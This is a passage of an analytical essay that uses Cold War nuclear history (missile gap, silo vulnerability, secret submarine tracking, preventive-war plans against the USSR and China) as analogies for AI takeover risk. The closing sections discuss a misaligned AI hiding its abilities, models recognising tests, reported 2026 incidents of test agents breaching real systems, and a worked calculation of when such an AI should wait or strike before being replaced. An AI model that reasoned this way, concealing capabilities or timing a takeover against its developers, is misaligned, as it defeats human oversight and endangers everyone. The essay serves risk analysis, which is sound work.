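The improved missiles had a CEP of about 350 to 400 meters, not 220 to 280. American intelligence had estimated the CEP of the first multiple-warhead missiles at 470 meters and then 400, but it was actually 650 to 700. So the cautious estimate was already wrong before Team B made it worse. The table shows how much these errors mattered, using Bunn and Tsipis's lethal radius of 300 meters and reliability of 75 percent.

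| CEP | Where the figure comes from | Chance that one working warhead destroys a silo | Silos left out of 1,000 after two warheads each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 m | US estimate, improved missiles (most accurate) | 72% | 210 |
| 280 m | US estimate, improved missiles (least accurate) | 55% | 350 |
| 350 m | Soviet records, improved missiles (most accurate) | 40% | 490 |
| 400 m | Soviet records, improved missiles (least accurate) | 32% | 570 |
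| 700 m | Soviet records, earlier missiles (least accurate) | 12% | 830 |

Even the Soviet figures may overstate the missiles' accuracy, because the missiles flew only about 6,300 kilometers in the tests. They would have flown 8,000 to 9,000 kilometers in a real attack, and accuracy gets worse with distance. The SS-19's warheads were also less powerful than Americans believed, about 400 kilotons instead of 550.

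American estimates of how much blast pressure Soviet silos could withstand were also wrong. Podvig cites estimates of 5,000 pounds per square inch and even 15,000 to 25,000. According to Kataev's papers, the strongest silos could withstand 1,500, and in 1979 only 24 percent were that strong. Another 41 percent could withstand no more than 150, and most of those could withstand only 30. A half-megaton explosion produces 40 pounds per square inch at 1,400 meters, so an American warhead could miss one of the weakest silos by that distance and still destroy it.

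This mattered because American analysts compared what each side would have left after an attack. In 1978 they thought about 650 Soviet land-based missiles could survive an American first strike. Podvig puts the number available for retaliation in 1979 at about 300. By the formula, at least three-quarters of the American silos would have survived an attack by the Soviet missiles deployed before 1979. So if either side's land-based missiles faced a window of vulnerability, the Soviet Union's did.

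Podvig concludes that the American window did not exist and that the Soviet Union "never had the capability" to destroy most of the Minuteman force. The second claim goes slightly too far, because he calculates that the Soviet Union was barely able to destroy 75 percent of the silos in 1991, the year it collapsed. In 1981, American intelligence thought a Soviet attack could already destroy 75 to 80 percent. Podvig's evidence is much stronger for the early and middle 1980s, the years Americans were worried about.

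Most of these figures come from one collection of papers, but American intelligence independently reached a similar result in 1985, when it revised its estimate of the SS-19's CEP from about 220 meters to about 390. Gordon's *CIA Downgrades Estimate* reported that key officials no longer thought the missile could threaten American silos in a first strike, although the Defense Intelligence Agency disagreed. A Pentagon official quoted in *U.S. Study Finds a Soviet ICBM Is Less of a Threat* replied that the Soviet Union still had 3,000 warheads on its more accurate SS-18s, three for every Minuteman silo. But the Soviet records give the improved SS-18 a CEP of 370 meters, hardly better than the SS-19's.

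Podvig also doubts that the Soviet Union was trying to acquire a first-strike capability. After a fierce internal debate around 1970, its leaders chose to put multiple-warhead missiles in stronger silos so that more warheads would survive to retaliate. They protected missile electronics against radiation and designed guidance systems that let missiles launch within three minutes of a nuclear attack on their silos. In 1980 they shelved a guided warhead that would have been much more accurate. They also planned for 6,200 to 6,500 land-based warheads, while American intelligence predicted about 10,000.

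This is good evidence about what the Soviet Union prioritized, but a force that can survive an attack can also start one. Leitenberg writes that Soviet targeting doctrine called for a preemptive strike until at least 1968–69, and apparently until 1975. He also finds strong evidence that American commanders intended to strike preemptively, so neither country's plans would have reassured the other.

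### What can still be said for the alarm

American officials did not have Kataev's papers, and they had to decide long before a threat arrived. The small missile the commission proposed in 1983 would not have been ready until the early 1990s. If the government had waited for proof that its silos were vulnerable, it could have spent most of a decade without a replacement for them.

They were also right about the direction of Soviet technology. Missiles with a CEP of about 220 meters entered service in 1988. In 1983 Bunn and Tsipis, who thought the threat was greatly exaggerated, still expected Soviet accuracy to double within about a decade. They calculated that an attack could then destroy more than 80 percent of the Minutemen even if some things went wrong. Had the Soviet Union survived and kept replacing its missiles, American silos might have been in real danger by the mid-1990s, about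 ten years later than predicted.

This is the best remaining defense, but it supports only some of what the United States did. It is a good argument for moving missiles out of silos or spreading warheads over more missiles, but a poor one for putting ten-warhead missiles in the existing silos. Even an accurate forecast about silos would not have shown that the Soviet Union could disarm the United States, because American submarines would still have been at sea.

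The commission also feared that the Soviet advantage in destroying hardened targets might encourage Soviet leaders to take risks against America's allies. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP) reprinted parts of the report in 2024 and called it "surprisingly contemporary", particularly its advice to study what a specific opponent fears. That advice is sound regardless of how accurate the SS-19 was. But the Soviet advantage was much smaller than the commission believed, because many Soviet silos were weak and Soviet missiles were less accurate than it thought.

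### The weapons that followed

The United States was considering the MX and the Trident II submarine missile before the alarm peaked. In January 1978 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a mobile MX force would add $25.2 billion to the cost of strategic forces through 2000, and a Trident II force $28.7 billion. The belief in a window of vulnerability made these programs much easier to justify. Podvig thinks it also helped open the way for Reagan's missile defense program, the Strategic Defense Initiative.

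The budget office had warned that putting MX missiles in silos would add to crisis instability. A large enough force could destroy over 90 percent of Soviet land-based missiles if the United States fired first, but would itself be exposed to a Soviet attack. The commission answered that 100 MX missiles would carry too few warheads to attack every Soviet silo. The United States eventually deployed only 50.

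The United States also kept its silo-based missiles ready to launch under attack, which von Hippel describes as an interim measure that has lasted some 50 years. In a passage he quotes, General George Lee Butler, who commanded American strategic nuclear forces in the early 1990s, says planners had to destroy 80 percent of the enemy's nuclear forces and realized they could not guarantee that if the president waited out an attack. They therefore built a system that "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch" before the first warhead arrived.

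Meanwhile, American missile accuracy improved faster than Soviet accuracy. Von Hippel argues that the MX, deployed from 1986, and the Trident II, deployed from 1990, created a real window of vulnerability for Soviet silos, and later for Russian and Chinese ones. The Trident II probably mattered more, because the 50 MX missiles carried only 500 warheads and the Soviet Union still had more than 1,000 silos.

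The Soviet Union could protect some of its missiles by putting them on trucks and trains. By 1990 it had about 290 truck-mounted Topol missiles and 33 missiles on trains, out of almost 1,400 land-based missiles. Von Hippel treats the mobile missiles as a response to the new American weapons, but those weapons can't have been the only cause. The Soviet government already knew how weak many of its silos were, and Soviet engineers had worked on mobile missiles since the 1960s. They began developing the Topol in 1977, nine years before the United States deployed its first MX.

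## Whether a capability nobody knows about changes anything

Americans spent years worrying about a mostly imaginary Soviet threat to their missile silos. A state can also have an advantage that its rival never suspects. State A may or may not have some military advantage, and state B may or may not believe that A has it.

| | B believes in it | B does not believe in it |
|---|---|---|
| A has it | The American lead in long-range missiles after October 1961 | American tracking of Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s |
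| A does not have it | The supposed Soviet lead in missiles, 1957–61; the threat to American silos in the early 1980s | The supposed Soviet lead in missiles after October 1961 |

None of the real advantages in the table was a complete disarming capability, but they show that a country's actual power can differ from what people believe it to be. That mismatch may not last. People stopped believing in the Soviet missile lead when American satellites photographed the launch sites, and Soviet leaders learned of the submarine tracking from spies.

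### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. Khrushchev then claimed far more than his country had achieved. In an interview reported in Time's *Shooting Match*, he said that nobody could stop Soviet missiles and challenged the United States to a rocket-shooting contest. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organized mass production of intercontinental missiles. The CIA accepted this as fact in a paper that June, according to an agency history reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

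When his son asked why he exaggerated the number of Soviet missiles, Khrushchev answered that the number mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The Soviet Union had only two intercontinental missiles in service at the end of 1960. The United States had put its first into service in September 1959 and never had fewer than the Soviet Union.

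Khrushchev's claims were easy to believe because American analysts had so little other evidence. They knew of a few flight tests and could make rough guesses about factory capacity. In late 1957 the CIA expected 100 Soviet missiles by 1960, and Air Force intelligence expected 500. These were estimates of how many the Soviet Union could build, but politicians compared them with the number the United States planned to build. In a Senate speech on August 14, 1958, John F. Kennedy warned that the most dangerous years would be 1960 to 1964, although he granted that the United States would still have enough weapons to devastate the Soviet Union.

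The bluff brought Khrushchev few identifiable gains. In late 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to accept his terms on Berlin, but he dropped the deadline when NATO stayed united. Meanwhile, the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programs. The real Soviet tests would have prompted some of this anyway, but the boasts made the danger look more urgent. Khrushchev had to face these programs without the missiles he had claimed.

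To expose the bluff, American intelligence had to show that missiles were absent from a very large country. U-2 spy planes had photographed the test ranges but missed most of the places where the Soviet Union might have deployed missiles. In August 1960, the first fully successful Corona satellite returned more usable pictures than all 24 U-2 flights. By September 1961, analysts had good coverage of more than half of the areas most likely to hold missiles and had found five confirmed or possible launch complexes, according to *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, an intelligence estimate since published by the U.S. State Department.

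Satellite coverage of half the territory was enough to rule out a large force. In 1960 the Air Force had predicted about 200 launchers by the middle of 1961. At eight launchers per complex, that meant 25 complexes. If each had an even chance of being in the area covered, analysts should have found about 12, and the chance of finding five or fewer was about one in 500. It was much harder to rule out a small force. The Air Force's intelligence chief still thought there were about 50 launchers, which would need only six or seven complexes, and finding five of those would not have been very surprising.

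Senior officials had stopped believing in the missile gap before the formal estimate changed. Gilpatric recalled in an interview published by WGBH that they had concluded by February or March 1961 that the United States was ahead. His October speech announcing the lead was partly a warning to Moscow about Berlin. In a 1986 interview held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, he said he also meant it to persuade NATO allies to strengthen their conventional forces. The government could risk revealing the lead because the Soviet Union could not build hundreds of long-range missiles in a few months. But it could move shorter-range missiles closer to the United States, and a year later it sent some to Cuba.

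### Submarines that were easier to find than they seemed

The American advantage at sea was mostly secret. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, argue that the United States became much better at finding Soviet submarines and mobile missiles than most experts realized. It used underwater listening systems, intercepted radio signals and, later, satellites. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praises the research but predicts that defenders of the usual view will object to its frequent use of words such as "likely" and "could have". Much of the evidence is still classified, so Long and Green's case that the United States often knew where Soviet submarines were is stronger than their case for how many it could have sunk at once.

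American leaders kept the tracking secret because they feared that the Soviet Union would make its submarines quieter if it found out. A spy ring eventually told Moscow, and the Soviet Union made them quieter. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, write that the United States needed years to recover even part of its ability to track them.

Until then, the tracking could not have made Soviet leaders more willing to compromise, because they did not know about it, but it might have changed American behavior. In the earlier model of a crisis, reducing a state's expected loss from 100 to 40 raised the risk it would accept from about 9 to 20 percent. Suppose states A and B both start with an expected loss of 100, and A secretly reduces its own to 40. B thinks the two are evenly matched, so it enters the crisis hoping that A will back down first. A holds on, and B gives in only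 when the risk of war reaches about 9 percent. If B had known about A's advantage, it might have stayed out of the crisis, so a secret advantage can make a crisis more likely without deterring anyone.

Some country may have a similar secret today. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'*, thinks it highly unlikely that new technology will threaten missile submarines in the coming decades. Of the technologies he examined, only AI analysis of sonar signals would improve detection, and only gradually. Cote (2019) also considers fears of transparent oceans unfounded, "at least from a US perspective". A public study can't rule out a secret program, but Sanchez argues from what the technologies can do rather than from the absence of news about them. His study is therefore better evidence than the confidence of Cold War analysts was.

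### When to reveal an advantage

Green and Long study what they call clandestine capabilities, which may stop working once the other side understands them. A new tank, by contrast, still works after the enemy learns about it. If a state reveals a clandestine capability, its rival may find a countermeasure, but if the state hides it, the rival has no reason to act differently. The state could announce the capability without proving that it exists, but the rival may not believe the claim.

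In their account, whether A should reveal a secret capability depends mostly on how easily B could counter it and whether A has a substitute. Suppose that revealing the capability would bring A influence worth 2 a year until B adapted. The capability would be worth 100 in a war, and the chance of war is 10 percent, so A loses an expected 10 once B has adapted. If B needs ten years to adapt, A gains 20 and should reveal the capability. If B needs only two years, A gains 4 and should keep it secret. But if A has another system that would provide three-quarters of the same benefit in a war, its expected loss is only 2.5, and it should reveal the capability even if B adapts in two years.

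Green and Long give one example of hiding a capability and one of revealing it. According to East German intelligence, in the early 1980s the United States developed a way to disrupt the Soviet command system, including control of nuclear forces. The United States kept this secret because it had no substitute and the Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weakness fairly easily. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration revealed that it could listen to Soviet air defense communications. It had other ways to gather such intelligence, and it expected the Soviet air defense forces to resist an expensive overhaul.

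A state can sometimes show what a weapon does and still hide how it works. The United States let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft were effective, while allegedly feeding it false technical information. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting them.

Earlier scholars thought states had little reason to reveal secret capabilities. Green and Long (2019), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, find that states have more reason to do so in a long peacetime rivalry, when political influence matters every year and a war may never come. Secrecy also has a military drawback. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, notes that a weapon may perform badly, or not at all, if forces never practice with it under realistic conditions. A state may therefore misjudge its own secret capability as badly as others do.

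### What this means for the claim about AI

By Green and Long's reasoning, a misaligned AI that could defeat people only if they were unprepared would have strong reasons to hide that ability. This is the logic behind Bostrom's treacherous turn. The AI would lose any concessions it might have won with a threat, but people would have no reason to take countermeasures.

The Cold War evidence on coercion therefore doesn't test the claim about AI directly. Kroenig counted crises, and Sechser and Fuhrmann counted demands. In both sets of cases, governments usually had some idea of the forces they faced. If nuclear superiority won few concessions in those cases, it may be a poor tool for bargaining, but a hidden advantage could still win a fight. The submarine case doesn't show that it would, because the two navies never fought.

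A capability affects bargaining only if people believe it exists. A real capability can settle the outcome even if nobody knows about it, but only if it would still work once people discovered it. American tracking of Soviet submarines did not meet this condition, because the Soviet Union could reduce the advantage once it knew. Similarly, an AI has not settled the outcome if it would lose to people who understood what it could do, because a good test or a lucky discovery could end its advantage. If it would win even against fully informed people, discovery would no longer help them, and the AI would have much less need to hide.

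People could also believe that an AI has a capability it lacks, as Khrushchev's audience did about Soviet missiles. An AI might exaggerate what it could do to gain concessions, and a company might exaggerate to attract customers. Frightened people might shut down a harmless system. How much this matters depends on how well people can measure what an AI can do.

### What tests can and cannot detect

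Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, and that existing assessments are imprecise and often wrong. One widely used measure, METR's time horizon, is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A model with a true horizon of 20 hours could therefore be hard to tell from one with a horizon of 100.

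This limit of the tests matters even if no AI is hiding anything. A long horizon also doesn't show that a model could take over the world, since the tasks don't include defeating people who are trying to stop it.

A different problem arises if the model can tell that it is being tested. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, and concludes that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. American analysts could treat each satellite picture of a Soviet launch complex as a fair sample, because the complex did not change when a satellite was overhead. Evaluators can't assume that a model will behave the same way outside a test.

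A clean result becomes much less reassuring as the test gets less reliable. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20 percent chance that a model has some dangerous ability. If their test would detect the ability 90 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance to about 2 percent. If the test would detect it only 30 percent of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 15 percent.

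None of this shows that models are deliberately hiding dangerous abilities. A model might recognize a test because the questions look artificial, and still answer as it would have otherwise. But recognition makes intentions harder to test than abilities, because a model can appear well-intentioned just by behaving well when it thinks someone is watching, whereas it has to solve a difficult problem to show that it can.

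Developers who can't tell whether a model has a dangerous capability can assume that it does. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The missile gap also arose from planning for what an opponent could do rather than what it probably would do. That is a reason to keep checking the assumption, but an unnecessary safeguard costs much less than an unnecessary missile force and is easier to remove.

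### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported.

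The incidents are good evidence that a developer can lose track of what its agents are doing, even during a test. The attack on Hugging Face ended on July 13, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not discover until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. By then Hugging Face had already announced the attack. The agents had also worked together on a large scale in an experiment whose designers meant to keep them apart.

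These incidents are much weaker evidence of hidden capability. OpenAI was already measuring how well the agents could hack, so the surprise was mainly where they used that skill and how they cooperated. METR thought the agents' main aim was to understand how the evaluation scored them, which is very different from planning to take control. Anthropic's evaluations were misconfigured, so the people who set them up are partly to blame for those breaches.

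An AI that was hiding its strength until it could win would also have had good reason to avoid an attack like this. The discovery prompted the sort of response that Green and Long would expect. In August, according to Axios, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. But these reports cover agents that did something people noticed. An agent that could do more and had kept quiet would not appear in them, so we can't tell from them how common such agents are, or whether any exist.

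## Whether the holder of an advantage waits or strikes

An AI that does not reveal its abilities may be waiting for a better moment to act, or it may never act. States with a military advantage have faced a similar choice. If they usually chose not to attack, then an advantage is weaker evidence that its holder will attack than the argument about AI suggests. The United States twice considered attacking a weaker rival before that rival's nuclear forces could grow, but did not attack either time.

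### The American monopoly

The United States was the only nuclear power until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. American planners had always known that the monopoly would end. According to the military historian Gian Gentile, the idea of striking first at an enemy that was becoming able to attack from the air was widespread after 1945. Its supporters were often cryptic about it because it conflicted with a strong American ideal of never attacking first.

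In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews explicitly called in a speech for a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the government disowned his remarks. Days later the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, for talking openly about a preventive attack.

Marc Trachtenberg's article *A "Wasting Asset"* documents serious interest in preventive war in the Air Force, at RAND and in both the Truman and Eisenhower administrations. The title refers to the American nuclear lead, which would lose its value as the Soviet arsenal grew. He also thinks the changing balance affected policy short of war. American leaders avoided a showdown in 1950 and 1951, when they felt weak, and became more willing to escalate in Korea once rearmament had taken effect.

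Truman's government rejected preventive war in NSC-68, a secret policy paper of April 1950 that Paul Nitze's staff drafted. According to NSC-68, many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and the attack would probably not work. American bombers could do enormous damage, but the Soviet Union would probably not surrender, and its army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. A committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had concluded a year earlier that even an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the country.

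President Eisenhower had a much larger arsenal. In September 1953, a month after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device, he wrote to his secretary of state that the United States might someday have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best available moment. But the following June he asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins. By the end of 1954, his official policy ruled out preventive war.

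Truman's restraint is poor evidence about how a state with a real disarming capability would behave, because his advisers did not think they had one. Eisenhower's restraint is somewhat better evidence, because he was more confident of winning. He still saw little use in a victory.

### China, 1963–64

A decade later the United States had an overwhelming lead over its rival China, which had no nuclear weapons but was building its first. President Kennedy dreaded a Chinese bomb. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) cites an official's recollection, found in declassified records, that Kennedy had wondered aloud about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy China's few nuclear sites.

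Nitze, by then an assistant secretary of defense, asked the Joint Chiefs how the United States could make China accept a ban on nuclear tests. In April 1963 they answered with options ranging from diplomatic pressure to sabotage, a blockade, bombing and the use of a small nuclear weapon. They warned that China might retaliate if the United States acted alone, and thought Soviet support could determine whether the result was a wider war or a quick Chinese retreat. In July Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether Khrushchev would take action against China or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. He predicted that having the bomb would make China more restrained, because the countries without one shouted the loudest.

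American officials kept planning without him. That September, Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid, and Kennedy asked whether planes could carry 300 to 500 men that far inland without being shot down. In December the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for conventional bombing, but it required so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

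Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, did more than anyone to weaken the case for a strike. He argued that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power in Asia, since American forces could reach China but Chinese forces could not reach the United States. In April 1964 he added that the United States might not know about every site, and that destroying the known ones would gain perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground. He also warned that China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and that much of the world would condemn an unprovoked attack.

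He was right to worry about the targets. American analysts expected China to use plutonium and suspected that a plant at Baotou was a plutonium reactor. The first Chinese bomb used enriched uranium instead, and a raid on Baotou alone would have left the enrichment plant at Lanzhou intact.

Some senior officials still liked the idea. McGeorge Bundy, who remained national security adviser after Kennedy's death, wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. Burr and Richelson (2001) are less sure what he meant, since he may only have wanted more analysis. Their document collection, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*, includes Bundy's own record of a meeting on September 15, 1964, where President Johnson's advisers opposed an unprovoked American attack but were still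 willing to act jointly with Moscow. Johnson was also campaigning for election and wanted no confrontation. China tested its bomb a month after the meeting.

China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons, so fear of that does not explain the decision. The likely gain from a strike was small because the United States would remain far stronger than China after the test. Under the Fearon-Powell condition described earlier, a small shift in power is seldom worth a war.

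The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow concluded in *Windows of Opportunity* (1984) that states seldom exploit such windows. Both American cases fit his conclusion, but others do not. German leaders in 1914 wanted a war before Russia grew stronger. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and it attacked Iran's nuclear sites, with American help, in 2025. The Iraqi and Syrian raids each had one main target within reach of Israeli aircraft, and Israel could expect to survive the response. The American plans for China required many flights against distant sites that analysts only partly understood. States seem more willing to use an advantage when a single raid is enough than when they have to start a major war.

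### When an AI would wait

Suppose a misaligned AI has a 20 percent chance of taking over if it tries now. If it waits for a better opportunity, there is a 30 percent risk that its developers will replace or retrain it first. If its chance would later be 90 percent, waiting gives it a 63 percent chance overall (0.7 × 0.9), so it waits, but if its chance would later be 25 percent, waiting gives it 17.5 percent, so it acts now. Waiting is the better choice when the later chance is above about 29 percent.

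In general, an AI does better to wait if its chance of success is growing faster than the risk of replacement reduces it. An AI that might be replaced may therefore act before it is certain to win. Suppose the AI cares only about taking over, and its chance of success starts at 20 percent and rises by two percentage points a month. The table shows when it would do best to act and what would then happen.

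| Risk of replacement each month | When the AI acts | Replaced before acting | Tries and fails | Tries and succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | After 23 months, with a 66% chance | 50% | 17% | 33% |
| 5% | After 9 months, with a 38% chance | 37% | 39% | 24% |
| 10% | At once, with a 20% chance | 0% | 80% | 20% |

In this example, replacing AIs more often makes a successful takeover less likely but a failed attempt much more likely. People might learn a great deal from a failed attempt, though it could also be a catastrophe.

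The AI's chance of winning could also fall over time, because of a rival AI, as in Sotala's example, or because its developers fixed a security flaw it was relying on. It would then have a reason to act immediately, even if nobody planned to replace it. Early, clumsy attempts would therefore not show that later AIs were also incapable of winning, because the AIs that expected to become stronger might still be waiting.

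So far the AI has had nothing to gain from peace. Suppose instead that a takeover is worth 100 to it, replacement or a failed attempt is worth nothing, and continuing to work peacefully is worth 30. Attacking now, with a 20 percent chance of success, is worth 20. If its chance would later be 25 percent, it would still prefer peace at that point, so waiting is worth 21 (a 70 percent chance of getting 30). An AI that would have attacked at once if peace were worth nothing therefore never attacks. But if its chance would later be 90 percent, attacking would then be worth 90 and peace only 30. Decent prospects under peace can therefore stop an AI from attacking at poor odds but fail to stop it once its odds are good.

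The AI might also mind replacement less if its successor shared some of its goals. If replacement were worth 15 instead of 0, waiting for the 25 percent chance would be worth 22 even without any benefit from peace, so the AI would again wait.

A promise not to replace the AI would make peace more attractive to it and remove the pressure to act early, but it would also let a patient AI wait safely until it was much stronger. The promise helps people most if they use the extra time to find out what the AI wants, or if they can stop its chance of a successful takeover from rising.

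### Whether American restraint would carry over

Of the American reasons for not striking, doubts about victory are the most likely to apply to an AI. Robert Johnson's objections to bombing China apply fairly directly. An AI might not know every way people could shut it down, and if it missed one, people might recover and rebuild their defenses where it could not reach them. But the American government still existed after 1964, with much the same interests as before. An AI that lets its opportunity pass may no longer exist to take a later one, so the same doubts would restrain it less.

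Moral scruples restrained Americans partly because a president needed other people to carry out an attack and support him afterwards. A misaligned AI might also have scruples, since training could make it reluctant to kill even if it failed to give the AI all the right goals. But nobody could rely on this without knowing how the AI would weigh that reluctance against what it might gain.

Elections and alliances are weaker parts of the analogy. An AI has no voters. It might depend on human helpers or on other AIs, and any of them could refuse to take part or warn people, which would give it a reason to be careful. But it might no longer need them once it had won, whereas the United States expected to go on living among its allies and critics if it bombed China.

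An AI might answer Eisenhower's question about what to do with a ruined country differently. It would not have to govern anybody, and if it no longer depended on human industry, it might not care how much of that industry survived. The American record is therefore little reassurance about an AI whose goals and needs are unknown, though it is a reason to doubt that every holder of an advantage strikes.

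### Sabotaging a rival's AI

The side that fears a rival's advantage also has to decide whether to wait. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect governments not to wait if a rival tries to dominate the world with AI. The rival's developers might lose control of a superintelligence, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and use it against other countries. To prevent either outcome, other governments could threaten to sabotage the project. They might first secretly degrade the AI's training and, if that failed, bomb the data centers.

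Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and compare it to mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments agree on which actions would provoke which responses, put data centers far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside the centers.

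The comparison overlooks that mutual assured destruction lets a state wait until it has been attacked and then retaliate, while MAIM requires it to attack first, because it may be too late once the rival succeeds. The state must therefore judge in advance how dangerous the rival's project will become. In this respect, MAIM is closer to the plans for bombing China than to a second-strike capability.

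Hendrycks and colleagues cite as precedents the American plans for China and the philosopher Bertrand Russell's call for a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Neither led to an attack. These precedents show that people consider preventive attacks when they are frightened enough, but also that governments often decide against them.

A government might still find sabotage easier to order than Kennedy did, because a cyberattack is harder to trace than a bombing raid and so much closer to his anonymous airplane. The stakes might also be higher, because the United States could live with a few Chinese bombs, whereas a country facing a hostile superintelligence might expect to lose its independence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses this to argue against racing to build superintelligence. If the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, rivals would have good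 reason to risk a limited attack before the project was finished. They would hold back only if they did not understand the danger, did not know about the project or thought they could win the race themselves.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the MAIM argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is, using China and the United States as the example. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI development by at least six months. If both claims hold, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance that all of them hold.

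Delaney collects objections to the argument from researchers at RAND and elsewhere. China would have to fear that an attack on American soil would escalate, perhaps to nuclear war. It might hope to copy American advances quickly enough to avoid falling far behind. There is also no obvious point at which an AI project would provoke an attack, because a company can add computers a few at a time. Delaney replies that a threat can deter even if nobody knows exactly what would trigger it, and that China could make its limits clearer by starting with minor sabotage.

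*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places RAND's Zachary Burdette and colleagues (2025) among the most skeptical writers on preventive attacks over AI, and Hendrycks and colleagues at the other extreme. The nuclear record supports the skeptics on bombing, but less so on covert sabotage, which Kennedy's and Johnson's officials kept considering after they had begun to doubt the case for air raids.

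### Promising not to use an advantage

Patell and Guest ask whether the leading country could prevent such attacks by convincing its rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if it became able to. They identify two problems. An aggressive government could gain so much from breaking the promise that it would accept a damaged reputation or a financial penalty. And a government that makes the promise sincerely may have different leaders or ambitions by the time it is able to break it.

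American policy toward China changed in this way, though toward restraint. Kennedy was strongly attracted to a strike, but Lyndon Johnson, who succeeded him in November 1963, eventually let China's nuclear test go ahead. Chinese leaders could not have predicted that from Kennedy's remarks, and a future government might instead shift from restraint toward a strike.

Public promises are therefore the weakest of the measures Patell and Guest consider. A country could also write respect for other states' sovereignty into the rules its AIs follow, or change who may authorize the AIs' use. The most convincing measures would make an attack difficult or impossible, not just less worthwhile, but many of these depend on technology that does not exist yet.

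Reassurance becomes much easier if rivals are unsure about the danger. They may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leading country will get one, or that it would use one against them. Suppose a rival would start a war if it thought the chance of an attack on its survival was above 10 percent. If the rival were certain that the leader would gain a decisive advantage, the leader would have to persuade it that the chance of misuse was no more than 10 percent. If the rival thought there was a 50 percent chance that such an advantage was possible, and a 50 percent chance that the leader would get one if so, a 40 percent chance of misuse would be low enough. The leader's promise not to misuse its advantage might also have to last only until the rival caught up.

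Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, likewise think preventive war is especially plausible if the leading country can't credibly promise restraint. This is partly why they prefer cooperation to a race.

A misaligned AI would find it even harder to reassure people, because good behavior would prove little about its goals. It could reassure them most convincingly by giving up the ability to break its promises, perhaps by running only on machines that people could reliably switch off, but it would then lose the advantage that people feared.
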